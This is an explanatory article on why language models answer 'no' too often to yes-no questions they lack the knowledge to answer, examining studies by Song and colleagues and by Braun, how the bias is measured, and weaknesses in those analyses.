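# Why language models answer "no" to yes-no questions they lack the knowledge to answer

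## Yes-no questions and what a model has stored

Negative bias is the tendency of a large language model to answer "no" to yes-no questions more often than "no" is correct. Researchers usually look for it on tests where about half the correct answers are "yes", so that a surplus of "no" is easy to see. A mistaken "no" looks the same as a correct one, so the bias can mislead anyone who uses a model to check a claim.

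Jan Francis played Penny in the British sitcom *Just Good Friends*. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered "No" when asked "Did Jan Francis play Penny in Just Good Friends?" The model answered "Yes" when the same question came after a text about the sitcom.

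The second answer is easier to explain than the first, because the model now had a text to draw on. Qwen also got the underlying trivia question wrong when the researchers asked it in open form, where it had to supply the answer itself, so a mistaken association may explain this particular "No". It is stranger when a model says it cannot answer an open question but answers "No" once someone rephrases it as a yes-no question.

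Nothing about yes-no questions in general makes "no" the obvious answer for a model that lacks the relevant knowledge. On a test where half the claims are true, a model with no information about a claim has no more reason to deny it than to affirm it. One might expect its guesses to split evenly, or even to lean towards "yes". People who fill in surveys tend to agree with whatever the survey puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether language models do the same. Models that take images as well as text have a reputation for leaning towards "yes", as *VaPR* (2025) notes.

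### How a model arrives at one word

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines a language model as a computational system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The system actually works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it returns a probability for each token that could come next. In the textbook's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the text "so long and thanks for". To generate a sentence, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

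A language model also answers questions by predicting the next token. To find out whether "I like Jackie Chan" is a positive or a negative sentence, Jurafsky and Martin write a prompt that ends just before the answer, then compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. A yes-no question works the same way, with "Yes" and "No" as the options. In their basic prompt, Song and colleagues tell the model that it "MUST answer with Yes or No" and end with the word "Answer:", so the next token should be the whole answer.

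A model's first token may be neither "yes" nor "no". If it begins "As an AI model I cannot...", the first token is "As" and there is no answer to score. The same word can also be written in several ways. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "yes", does the same for "no", and discards the rest. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, likewise combine the probabilities of "Yes" with and without a leading space, and record whichever answer is more probable.

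Once the other tokens are out of the way, the contest comes down to two numbers. Before it produces probabilities, a model computes a raw score for every token, called a logit. *HealthContradict* (2025), a test of medical questions, turns the two relevant scores into a probability like this:

$$p(\text{No}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{No}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{No}}}}$$

Here $z_{\text{Yes}}$ and $z_{\text{No}}$ are the raw scores, and the probabilities depend only on the difference between them. If the score for "No" is higher by 1, its probability is about 73%. If it is higher by 0.1, its probability is 52.5%. Software that always picks the more probable token will print "No" in both cases.

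Suppose a model has a small, constant bias towards "No", worth 0.1 on this scale. The bias doesn't change the answer when stored information moves the scores apart by 3 or 4, but it decides the answer when the model has almost no relevant information. A slight bias can therefore produce a long run of "no" answers on exactly the questions the model cannot answer. This arithmetic doesn't prove that real models work this way or explain where such a bias would come from.

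### Counting the errors

A positive item is a test question whose correct answer is "yes", and a negative item is one whose correct answer is "no". Researchers often make both kinds from the same fact. Song and colleagues, for example, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to convert ordinary questions into yes-no ones. Their instructions to GPT-4o include a worked example that starts from the question of which country the director of the film *Hotel By The Hour* is from. The correct answer is Austria. The positive item is "Is the director of film Hotel By The Hour from Austria?", and the negative item replaces "Austria" with "United States". A model that can recall the director's nationality should get both right.

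For some of the tests in *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) used a simpler method. They kept the original question and added a proposed answer, as in "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?" For items where the correct reply was "no", they had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer.

There are two ways to get such questions wrong. A false negative is a "no" to a positive item, like Qwen's first answer about Jan Francis. A false positive is a "yes" to a negative item. The correct answers have matching names: a true positive is a "yes" to a positive item and a true negative is a "no" to a negative item. Two standard measures build on these counts:

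- Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct: true positives divided by true positives plus false positives.
- Recall is the share of the positive items that the model answered "yes": true positives divided by true positives plus false negatives.

High precision with low recall is the signature of a model that says "yes" rarely and is mostly right when it does.

On a test with 50 positive and 50 negative items, a model that answers "no" to everything gets every negative item right and every positive item wrong. Its accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss would get on average, and its recall is zero. Its precision is undefined because it never answers "yes". The table compares this model with a coin toss and a less extreme case. All the numbers are invented.

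| How the model answers | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% | undefined | 0% |
| Coin toss | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mostly "no" | 13 | 37 | 2 | 48 | 61% | 87% | 26% |

Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the first two rows. The third model has the highest accuracy and is best in that sense, but it gives the wrong answer to about three in four questions about true claims. Accuracy would be even more misleading on an unbalanced test. If the correct answer to 90 of 100 questions were "no", the model that always says "no" would score 90%.

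Several fixes exist. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) computes accuracy separately for questions whose answer is "yes" and those whose answer is "no", and reports the lower figure. That gives 0% for the first row, 50% for the second and 26% for the third. Bhatt and Ivanova instead compare the share of questions for which the model gives each answer with the share for which that answer is correct. They add up the gaps between these shares and halve the sum. For the model that always says "no", the gap is 0.5 for each answer, so the result is 0.5, the largest value possible on a balanced yes-no test. The coin toss gets 0, which is right for a measure of bias, but a model can score 0 without knowing any of the answers.

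### What "stored" means

Language models are trained largely to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, and they pick up facts in the process. A model can better continue the sentence "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" if it has stored the name "Virginia Woolf". Training changes the model's parameters, which are the numbers it uses in its calculations. Qwen2.5-7B has about 7 billion parameters, and the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models has 405 billion.

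Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its parameters, without text supplied in the prompt. Researchers find out what a model can recall by asking it questions, because it contains no list of facts they could read, and the wording of a question can affect the reply. When they say a model "knows" something, they usually mean that it gives the right answer when asked in a particular way. Song and colleagues sorted their test questions on this basis, separately for each model, before they looked at the yes-no answers.

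A closed-book question comes with no supporting text, so the model can draw only on its parametric knowledge. The alternative is to supply a text that contains the relevant facts, as in a reading comprehension exam. Many commercial systems do something similar when they run a search first and add the results to the prompt. Qwen's two answers about Jan Francis came from these two set-ups. A supplied text doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since the model still has to use it, and the text may contradict what the model has stored.

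Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Confidence can be measured as the probability the model gives to its chosen answer. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. If a model has no information about 100 questions, half with the correct answer "Yes" and half "No", and it answers "No" to all of them with 90% confidence, it will be right 50 times, so it is badly overconfident. A well-calibrated model would give both answers a probability close to 50%, but it might still answer "No" every time if "No" was always slightly more probable. So calibration and bias are related, but good calibration does not by itself produce an even mix of answers.

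Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out its reasoning before it answers. The version in the 2025 study adds the sentence "Let's think step by step", lets the model write, and then asks it to return only the answer. The answer still depends on whether "yes" or "no" is more probable, but the model now predicts it from text that includes its own reasoning. This should help with a question like the one about *Hotel By The Hour*, where the model needs to recall who directed the film before it can say where the director comes from. However, any doubt or mistake in the reasoning also becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its answer.

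### The first description and the open disputes

In *Large Language Models are Skeptics* (June 2024), Song, Yu and Yoon of Seoul National University described the tendency as a new category of bias, which they called the "false negative problem". They studied it by asking models to judge statements true or false against a supplied text, rather than to answer closed-book questions. They wrote the statements in pairs, one saying that the answer to a question is "Yes" and the other that the answer to the same question is "No".

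In one example, the question is whether quartz could be useful to humans if plants died off and there was no oxygen. The correct answer is "yes". Given a short passage about quartz, ChatGPT correctly judged the statement with the answer "No" to be false, but it also judged the statement with the answer "Yes" to be false. These verdicts can't both be correct, and a gap in the model's knowledge of minerals would not explain why it rejected both statements.

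Two months later an overlapping team, Yu and colleagues, extended the work to yes-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. They used the term "negative bias", as does the 2025 study. The 2025 study aimed to fill perceived gaps in this earlier work, and most of the disputes start there.

Researchers disagree mainly about what a surplus of "no" answers consists of. Song and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "No" when asked whether 1+1 equals 2. The model may have the sum wrong, or it may only favour the word "No" and would have got the sum right if it could have answered in other words. They try to separate the two explanations by asking the same questions in a second format that doesn't use the word. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, argues that an ordinary yes-no question combines three things: the verdict on the claim, the word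 that expresses the verdict, and that word's position in the list of options. If the prompt always says "Yes or No" in that order, a model that favours the last option will look the same as a model that favours "No".

It is also unclear what role ignorance plays. The 2025 study proposes that models answer "no" as a shortcut when they lack the knowledge to answer. This may not be a fault. Outside a balanced test, a person who has never heard of a supposed fact may have decent grounds to doubt it, and the same might be true of a model. Experiments can more directly test how much of the tendency remains when the model is given the facts, is allowed to say it doesn't know, or reasons before answering.

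## Preferring the word "no" or judging the claim false

Song and colleagues give two explanations for a model wrongly answering "No" to "Is 1+1 equal to 2?" The model may have a semantic-level negative bias, which is a tendency to judge claims false however it has to express the judgement, or a format-level negative bias, which is a tendency to favour the word "No" whatever it means in the question.

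A model may answer "no" because it prefers the word or because it judges the claim false, so researchers have to rephrase the question and see whether the model still favours the negative answer. One way is to remove the word "no" from the options, for example by having the model write a letter to choose between "1+1 equals 2" and "1+1 does not equal 2". If it judges the claim false, it should pick the denial. If it only favours the word "no", it should choose as accurately as its arithmetic allows.

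Another way to tell the two biases apart is to ask a question in which "no" means the claim is true, such as "Do you disagree that 1+1 equals 2?" A model that judges the claim false should answer "Yes", while a model that favours the word "no" should still answer "No", which happens to be correct. Reversing the claim isn't enough, because a model with either bias could answer "No" to both "Is 1+1 equal to 2?" and "Is 1+1 different from 2?", much as ChatGPT rejected both statements about quartz.

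There was already some evidence that how a model is asked can change what it appears to believe. *Say What You Mean!* (2023) tested models on negative facts such as "lions don't live in the ocean", which people rarely write down. Models often failed to build valid sentences from keywords when the sentences depended on these facts, yet they could correctly answer yes-no questions about the same facts.

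### One question in three formats

Song and colleagues illustrate their formats with the question "Do restaurants associate meatballs with the wrong country of origin?" The correct answer is "yes". The question comes from StrategyQA, a set of yes-no questions that require some unstated reasoning.

| Format | What the model sees | How it says "yes" | How it says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-no | The question, with an instruction to answer Yes or No | Yes | No |
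| Labelled yes-no | The question, then the options "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" | (A) | (B) |
| Option | An instruction to select the correct statement: (A) is the claim about meatballs, (B) is the same claim with "don't" | (A) | (B) |

The yes-no format and the labelled yes-no format differ mainly in what the model has to write. Both use the same question and include the words "Yes" and "No" in the prompt. The option format replaces "Yes" and "No" as answers with statements of what each would have meant.

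### Two scores

To measure how far a model leans towards "no" in any one format, Song and colleagues subtract its accuracy on positive items from its accuracy on negative items:

$$\Delta = \text{Acc}(\text{negative items}) - \text{Acc}(\text{positive items})$$

This negative lean ranges from −1 to 1. A model that always answers "no" scores 1, and a coin toss scores 0 on average. The previous section's invented model that answered mostly "no" was right on 96% of negative items and 26% of positive ones, so it scores 0.70.

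On a balanced test where every answer counts as "yes" or "no", the share of "no" answers is the average of the accuracy on negative items and the error rate on positive items, which equals (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is the lean. A lean of 0.4 therefore means that 70% of the answers are "no", and a lean of −0.4 means that 30% are.

The Negative Bias Score compares the lean in two formats:

$$\text{NBS} = 0.5 \times (\Delta_{\text{yes-no}} - \Delta_{\text{option}})$$

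Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.9 on negative items and 0.5 on positive items in the yes-no format, and 0.7 on both in the option format. Its lean is 0.4 in the yes-no format and 0 in the option format, so its NBS is 0.5 × (0.4 − 0) = 0.2. The model gives the answer meaning "no" 70% of the time in the yes-no format and 50% of the time in the option format, and the NBS is the difference between these shares. This difference can't be seen from overall accuracy, which is 70% in both formats.

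The subtraction is useful because a model can also lean towards "no" through a factual mistake. If it wrongly identifies the director of *Hotel By The Hour* as French, it should deny both the false claim that the director is Austrian and the true claim that the director is American. That produces a lean of 1 on this pair of questions, even without a preference for the word "no". The same mistake should appear in the option format, so the subtraction removes it.

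However, the subtraction also removes any general tendency to judge claims false, as long as that tendency is equally strong in both formats. A model that always gave the answer meaning "no" in both formats would have an NBS of 0. Song and colleagues define negative bias as how much a model's lean toward negative answers depends on the format, so the score doesn't measure how often a model wrongly says "no".

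### What changed when the word went away

Song and colleagues first compared the yes-no and option formats using MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. They converted the questions into both formats and grouped them by the number of reasoning steps. They tested four models released in 2024: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, and GPT-4o. The lean towards "no" was consistently smaller in the option format. They concluded that the preference for negative answers depends more on the form of the answer than on its content.

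The pattern holds less well on their other datasets. They used seven datasets and split each into three parts according to what the model knew, which gives 21 comparisons per model. By their published figures, Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o leaned more towards "no" in the yes-no format than in the option format in 59 of 63 comparisons. Mistral did so in only 7 of 21, and three of those came from MuSiQue. On one set of questions about linked Wikipedia facts, which Mistral had answered correctly in open form, its lean was −0.477 in the yes-no format and 0.468 in the option format. A preference for the word "no" can't explain why Mistral gave the answer meaning "no" about 26% of the time when it had to write the word and about 73% of the time when it could choose an option instead.

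Even on MuSiQue, a lean that is smaller in the option format may still be large. On the questions that Mistral had said it could not answer, its lean was 0.554 in the yes-no format and 0.387 in the option format. It gave the answer meaning "no" about 78% of the time in the yes-no format and 69% in the option format, so most of the lean remained without the word "no". Someone who looked only at the NBS, which is 0.08, might conclude that Mistral had hardly any problem with these questions.

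A high NBS can be just as misleading. On questions from another dataset, HotpotQA, that Llama had answered correctly in open form, its lean in the yes-no format was 0.013, so its answers were split almost evenly. In the option format its lean was −0.455, a strong tendency to pick the option meaning "yes". The resulting NBS of 0.23 looks like a clear negative bias, even though Llama wasn't saying "no" too often. It is safer to read the NBS alongside the two leans it comes from.

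### What the options contain

The comparison between formats is valid only if their questions are equivalent. This is easy to check for questions like the one about meatballs, where the options are a statement and its negation. It is harder for datasets such as MuSiQue, which contain open questions with short answers. Song and colleagues write that they built positive items from the correct answer and negative items from an incorrect one. This could mean that the model chose between two rival answers, such as "American" and "Norwegian".

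Asking a model to choose between two nationalities would be different from asking whether a singer is Norwegian. A model that lacks this knowledge might still assign a higher probability to "American", and it could then reject "Norwegian" without judging that claim by itself. Seeing the correct answer in the question would also help a model that has only partly learned it.

Song and colleagues avoided this, as the diagram of their method shows. In their example, the yes-no question is whether the performer of "When The Stars Go Blue" is Norwegian. The matching two-option question is what nationality the performer is, with the options "Norwegian" and "Other than Norwegian". One option is the claim and the other is its negation, so they mean the same as "yes" and "no".

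The wording of the options may still matter, because "other than Norwegian" is an odd reply to a question about someone's nationality, and a model may favour an option that names one. Consistent with this, Llama leaned towards the option meaning "yes" in all 12 comparisons on short-answer datasets, but in only 2 of 9 on yes-no datasets, where both options were full sentences. Qwen showed no such reversal, so not all models treat the phrase this way. But for Llama, part of the NBS on short-answer questions may come from an awkward option rather than from the word "no".

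GPT-4o wrote the statements for the yes-no datasets, and the examples in its instructions include "There is no warthog on Broadway" as the opposite of "There is a warthog on Broadway". The option format therefore means the model doesn't have to write a negative word, but the prompt may still contain one. The instructions also allow opposites without any negation. For example, the opposite of the statement that the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan is that it would sink.

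A more serious problem is that the option format changes the number of claims the model is shown. A yes-no question presents one claim, while the option format presents both that claim and its denial. A model biased toward rejecting any claim it is shown would tend to answer "No" to the yes-no question, but the bias would apply equally to both options. Its lean could therefore disappear in the option format even if the word "no" had never contributed to it. ChatGPT's verdicts on quartz suggest that models can behave like this. So the MuSiQue result is good evidence against a general tendency to believe denials, but weaker evidence against a tendency to reject whatever claim the question presents.

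The labelled yes-no format doesn't have this problem, because it presents a single claim in the same words as the yes-no format. Song and colleagues report that for every model except Mistral, switching from the yes-no to the labelled format usually lowered the lean towards "no" and raised the weighted F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the weighted version averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" in proportion to the number of items of each kind. One wouldn't expect F1 to rise if the lean had fallen because the models had begun to say "yes" indiscriminately.

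This is probably the study's best evidence for format-level bias, since the claim and the two possible verdicts stay the same. But in the published example "Yes" is option A and "No" is option B, so a preference for "A" would also reduce the number of "no" answers. Earlier work by Zheng and colleagues, which Song and colleagues cite, found that models favour particular option letters. Song and colleagues shuffled the options when they checked what the models knew about the yes-no datasets, but they don't describe any shuffling in the test itself.

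### Yes-no questions about legal texts

Survey researchers find the opposite bias in people, who tend to answer "yes". Because of this tendency, called acquiescence, people may respond differently to "Is the weather good?" than to "Is the weather good or bad?" The survey researcher Jon Krosnick estimated the effect at around 10%, and guides to survey design advise against yes-no questions for this reason. One possible explanation is that people don't like to contradict the supposed authority behind the questionnaire.

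In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Daniel Braun of Marburg University tested five models for the same tendency: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Small-24B, Gemma-2-27B and GPT-4o. He used nine classification tasks on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Each prompt contained the text to classify, so a wrong answer didn't necessarily come from a gap in the model's stored knowledge.

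Braun worded each question in five ways. For a task on whether a sentence contains a definition, the neutral wording was "What type of sentence is this?", with "Definition" and "Other" as the permitted answers. The plain yes-no wording was "Is the sentence defining a term?" The other three began "Do you agree that", "Don't you agree that" and "Do you disagree that". If models were acquiescent, they should have answered "yes" to the plain yes-no question more often than they chose "Definition" in response to the neutral one.

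In English, all five models did the reverse, answering "no" to the plain question more often than they answered B to the neutral one. The increase ranged from 31% for Llama-3.3-70B (from 1,626 to 2,131) to 203% for Mistral-Small-24B (from 690 to 2,088 out of about 3,400). Braun found no clear pattern in the other languages. The change ranged from −24% to +220% in German and from −29% to +536% in Polish. Because each of these languages had only one task, we can't tell whether the language or the task made the difference.

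A model can answer "no" more often than it answers B without answering "no" too often. A was the correct answer to about half of the English questions, but in the neutral wording Llama-3.1-8B chose it 86% of the time and Gemma 88%. In the plain yes-no wording, they answered "no" 41% and 29% of the time, which is still less often than "no" was correct. The other three models answered "no" to 62% or 63% of the questions, so only those three showed negative bias in this report's sense.

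In some tasks, models were clearly less accurate with the neutral wording. Braun asked whether each of 84 clauses stopped a party from soliciting the other side's customers, with "Restricted" and "Unrestricted" as the neutral answers. All five models chose "Restricted" for all 84, although only half of the clauses contained such a restriction. With "Yes" and "No" as the answers, every model got at least 94% right, and almost all of the extra "no" answers corrected a wrong "Restricted".

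Most of the English rise comes from one task, which concerned clauses that limit a party's liability and had "Cap" and "Uncapped" as the neutral answers. GPT-4o chose "Uncapped" for only 20 of 1,246 clauses but answered "no" 1,032 times when Braun asked whether the clause specified a cap. The two wordings may not have been equivalent for GPT-4o, since a clause about something else entirely doesn't specify a cap, but it would be strange to call it "Uncapped".

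Without the liability task, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B gave fewer "no" answers than B answers, and only the other three models show the rise. "No" was still too common on that task. GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small-24B each wrongly answered that there was no cap in roughly 400 of the 623 clauses that had one. These errors could come from a preference for the word "no" or from too narrow a definition of a cap.

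Braun's figures also show a small sign of something like acquiescence. In English, all five models said "no" less often to "Do you agree that" than to the plain question, and less often still to "Don't you agree that". For Llama-3.1-8B, the counts were 1,391, 1,115 and 862. "No" meant option B in both the plain and "Do you agree" wordings, so a fixed preference for the word wouldn't explain the drop between those two. The "Don't you agree" result is harder to interpret because "no" is an ambiguous reply to that question.

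### When "no" means agreement

The "disagree" wording tests whether models favour the word "no" or tend to judge the claim false. Anyone who thinks a sentence is a definition should answer "no" to "Do you disagree that the sentence is defining a term?", so "no" now corresponds to option A. Braun reports that "no" answers increased here too in four of the five models, and concludes that the models are biased towards the word "no", regardless of whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

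But he measures the increase against the number of B answers in the neutral wording, even though he labels "no" as equivalent to A in this condition. The table gives his English counts with both baselines, and the changes from A are calculated from those counts.

| Model | Neutral: A | Neutral: B | "No" to "Do you disagree" | Change from B | Change from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,915 | 479 | 1,390 | +190% | −52% |
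| Mistral-Small-24B | 2,704 | 690 | 734 | +6% | −73% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,985 | 409 | 1,605 | +292% | −46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,768 | 1,626 | 269 | −83% | −85% |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,265 | 1,476 | +17% | −31% |

A model that judged every text the same way under both wordings would give as many "no" answers here as it gave A answers before. A preference for the word "no" should push the number higher. Instead, the number fell in all five models, from 2,704 to 734 for Mistral-Small-24B.

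Some fall was to be expected, since the models had chosen A too often in the neutral wording. But "no" was the correct answer to about half of these questions, and the models gave it only between 8% and 47% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with a general preference for the word.

A tendency to reject the claim fits the results better. A model that rejects a claim answers "no" to the plain question and "yes" to the "disagree" question. In English, every model gave each of these answers more often than it answered B to the neutral question. However, the neutral wording produced so many A answers, at least in some tasks, that almost any other wording would look like a move towards rejection.

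The order of the answers could also explain why the "disagree" wording produced fewer answers equivalent to A. Braun named the option equivalent to "yes" first in the neutral wording so that order wouldn't affect the comparison, but he made an exception for the "disagree" wording, where "Yes" still comes first but means B. A model that favours the first answer would therefore choose A in the neutral wording and B in the "disagree" wording. This preference wouldn't explain why "no" became more common in the plain yes-no wording, where "Yes" also came first.

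Some models may also have missed the "dis" in "disagree". Kim, Koo and Lim report in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* that language models often miss how a negation changes the meaning of a question. Braun's appendix hints at this, although its labels are confusing. He writes that a "positive" answer in this condition means "no", but the totals in the appendix match the "yes" answers in his main table.

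If "positive" means "yes", Gemma did well on the task about soliciting customers. It said it disagreed that there was a restriction for 39 of the 42 clauses without one and for none of the 42 clauses with one. On the definition task it did the opposite, disagreeing that the sentence was a definition for 522 of 691 definitions but only 231 of 646 other sentences. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B show the same reversal on the definition task, which makes up well over a third of the English questions. If a model treats "disagree" as "agree", its "no" means B, and Braun's choice of baseline would be right for those answers.

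So the "disagree" results neither establish a preference for the word "no" nor rule one out for every model and task. To settle this, a researcher would have to separately vary the answer word, its place in the list and the verdict, the three factors Huang distinguishes.

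## How missing knowledge raises the share of "no" answers

Song and colleagues propose that models fall back on "no" when they lack knowledge. If so, the surplus of "no" answers should be largest on the questions a model can't answer. An ordinary test set isn't enough to check this, because it lists the correct answers but not which of them a particular model knows. Song and colleagues therefore had to find out what each model knew without asking it yes-no questions.

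### Sorting the questions

Song and colleagues used seven public datasets. StrategyQA, BoolQ and PubMedQA consist of yes-no questions, and those in PubMedQA are about biomedical research. TriviaQA, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA contain questions with short answers, and the last three require a model to combine several facts. Every dataset comes with texts that contain the relevant facts, but they left these texts out at this stage.

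For the short-answer datasets, the researchers asked each model the original question and told it to write "Unanswerable" if it could not answer. GPT-4o then judged whether the reply matched the correct answer, because a correct reply may be worded differently.

For the yes-no datasets, the model chose between a statement, its opposite and "I don't know" three times, with the options in a different order each time. Song and colleagues kept the question only if the model gave the same answer all three times. In both procedures, the model reasoned step by step before answering.

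The questions fall into three groups for each model: known items, which it answered correctly; wrongly known items, which it answered incorrectly; and absent items, for which it said it didn't know the answer. A question can be known for GPT-4o and absent for Qwen. Of roughly 2,370 MuSiQue questions, GPT-4o answered 750 correctly and 596 incorrectly, and said it didn't know the answer to 1,030. Qwen answered only 177 correctly and said it didn't know the answer to 1,579.

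The last step turned the sorted questions into test items. The yes-no datasets already had suitable questions, and GPT-4o converted the short-answer ones as described earlier, making about half of them positive items. For the negative items, it altered the correct answers to make wrong ones. It tried again whenever a wrong answer matched the tested model's own, so that the false claims did not include the model's own mistakes.

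Some groups had fewer than 50 positive or 50 negative items, so Song and colleagues added more from other parts of the dataset when any were available.

### The results for each group

The table shows how far the models lean towards "no" when the test itself includes no supporting text, no "I don't know" option and no written reasoning. Each figure for the lean is an average over the seven datasets, and the NBS is calculated from these averages.

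| Model | Items | Lean, option format | Lean, yes-no format | NBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Known | −0.185 | 0.099 | 0.14 |
| | Wrongly known | −0.212 | 0.308 | 0.26 |
| | Absent | −0.154 | 0.546 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Known | 0.115 | 0.335 | 0.11 |
| | Wrongly known | 0.185 | 0.564 | 0.19 |
| | Absent | 0.264 | 0.830 | 0.28 |
| Mistral-7B | Known | 0.000 | −0.150 | −0.08 |
| | Wrongly known | 0.033 | −0.061 | −0.05 |
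| | Absent | 0.130 | 0.055 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | Known | −0.101 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| | Wrongly known | −0.102 | 0.066 | 0.08 |
| | Absent | −0.156 | 0.271 | 0.21 |

All four models lean furthest towards "no" on absent items in the yes-no format. With equal numbers of true and false claims, Qwen's lean of 0.830 means it answered "no" about 91% of the time on these items, compared with 67% on known items. The share of "no" answers was about 77% on absent items and 55% on known items for Llama, 64% and 50% for GPT-4o, and 53% and 43% for Mistral.

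The published summary swaps two of Llama's averages, apparently by mistake. It lists Llama's lean on absent items as 0.638, but the seven dataset results average 0.546. The 0.638 is Llama's average weighted F1 score in the option format, which the summary lists as 0.546. Using 0.638 for the lean would give an NBS of 0.40 instead of 0.35.

Another figure is slightly too high. Song and colleagues write that the NBS is positive for absent items in 85.7% of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, which would be 24, but their detailed results give 23, or 82.1%.

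The count is weak evidence for the explanation, because the NBS is also positive in 22 of 28 combinations for known items and 21 of 28 for wrongly known ones. The groups differ in how large the score is.

Comparing each model with itself on the same dataset is more informative. In the yes-no format, the lean is higher on absent items than on known items in 25 of 28 cases. The three exceptions all come from PubMedQA, so even Mistral shows the pattern on the other six datasets. Outside biomedicine, then, there is quite solid evidence that these models answer "no" more often when their own responses indicate that they lack the knowledge.

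On PubMedQA, Llama, Mistral and GPT-4o lean towards "yes" on absent items (−0.240, −0.646 and −0.226). Song and colleagues collected some of these items differently, adding questions that a model, answering without reasoning first, had called unanswerable. But the models also tended to accept biomedical claims during the sorting. Of the 560 questions on which it took a side, Llama chose the statement meaning "yes" on 418, although that was correct on only 328. Perhaps a question about whether a particular protein influences survival in a particular cancer sounds like one a researcher would ask only if the answer was "yes".

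### Does the extra "no" depend on the format?

A higher share of "no" answers can have causes other than a preference for the word. Moving from known to absent items raises Llama's lean by 0.45 in the yes-no format but by only 0.03 in the option format. GPT-4o's lean rises by 0.27 in the yes-no format and falls slightly in the option format. For these two models, almost all of the increase depends on having to answer "yes" or "no".

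Qwen's lean toward negative answers rises by about 0.50 in the yes-no format and 0.15 in the option format, so nearly a third of the increase remains without the word "no". For Mistral, the increases are 0.21 and 0.13, so more than half remains. Mistral's average NBS is also negative for every group. Song and colleagues describe the effect of missing knowledge as a shortcut to a negative form of answer. This description fits Llama and GPT-4o well, Qwen partly and Mistral poorly.

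One of the clearest cases in their favour is GPT-4o's performance on 98 TriviaQA questions that it had called unanswerable. In the option format, it got about 87% of them right and accepted about nine in ten of the true claims. In the yes-no format, its published scores imply that it accepted only 24 of the 49 true claims and rejected 43 of the 49 false ones. GPT-4o could evidently tell most of the true claims from the false ones, but it denied about half of the true ones when it had to answer in one word.

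The sorting itself provides evidence on the other side, which Song and colleagues don't discuss. On StrategyQA the models chose between a statement and its opposite, so they didn't have to write "no" at all. These are the results for questions on which a model consistently took a side:

| Model | Chose correctly when the answer was "yes" | Chose correctly when the answer was "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 319 of 495 (64%) | 544 of 596 (91%) |
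| Qwen2.5-7B | 302 of 543 (56%) | 817 of 863 (95%) |
| Mistral-7B | 198 of 446 (44%) | 615 of 649 (95%) |
| GPT-4o | 638 of 782 (82%) | 950 of 1,005 (95%) |

All four models were much more likely to reject a true claim than to accept a false one. Mistral has the largest gap, equivalent to a lean of 0.50, although it shows the least negative bias by the NBS. A preference for the word "no" can't easily explain this. The models reasoned before choosing, which might have pushed them towards denial, but the result still looks like a semantic-level bias on this dataset. The direction can reverse on another subject, as it does on PubMedQA.

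### A shortcut, or a bias that was always there

The word "shortcut" suggests that a model does something different when it lacks knowledge. A constant bias could produce much of the same pattern, because a model that gets nearly everything right has no room to lean. If $a$ is its accuracy averaged over positive and negative items, and is at least one half, then

$$|\Delta| \le 2(1-a)$$

The lean can be at most 0.1 from zero at 95% accuracy, but it can reach 1 at 50% accuracy. A slight preference for "no" would therefore produce a much larger lean on absent items than on known ones even if its strength stayed constant, like the bias of 0.1 in the earlier example.

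The comparison is especially uneven on the three yes-no datasets because the option format uses the same pairs of statements as the sorting, so it largely repeats the question that put each item in its group. Models score between 0.92 and 1.00 on weighted F1 for known items and between 0.00 and 0.21 for wrongly known ones. The option-format lean has to stay near zero for both groups, since the model gets almost everything right or almost everything wrong, but it can be larger for absent items.

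Models also seem to prefer "no" when they aren't missing any facts. Bhatt and Ivanova found a moderate bias towards "No" in all 12 models they tested, on questions that included simple sums and reading comprehension. In a typical reading item, the model reads that Julie travelled to the park and is asked whether she is in the bedroom. On these items, the version of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training gave one of the two answers about 91% of the time, although the text contained everything it needed. The instruction-trained version split its answers about 63 to 37.

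However, a constant preference for "no" can't explain all of the 2025 results. Its effect could shrink to almost nothing on known items, but it couldn't produce the lean towards "yes" (a negative score) that some models show on them. On HotpotQA, Mistral's score in the yes-no format goes from −0.248 on known items to 0.227 on absent ones. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Llama's goes from −0.124 to 0.551 and GPT-4o's from −0.058 to 0.370. Something besides the strength of the evidence seems to change when the model lacks the answer.

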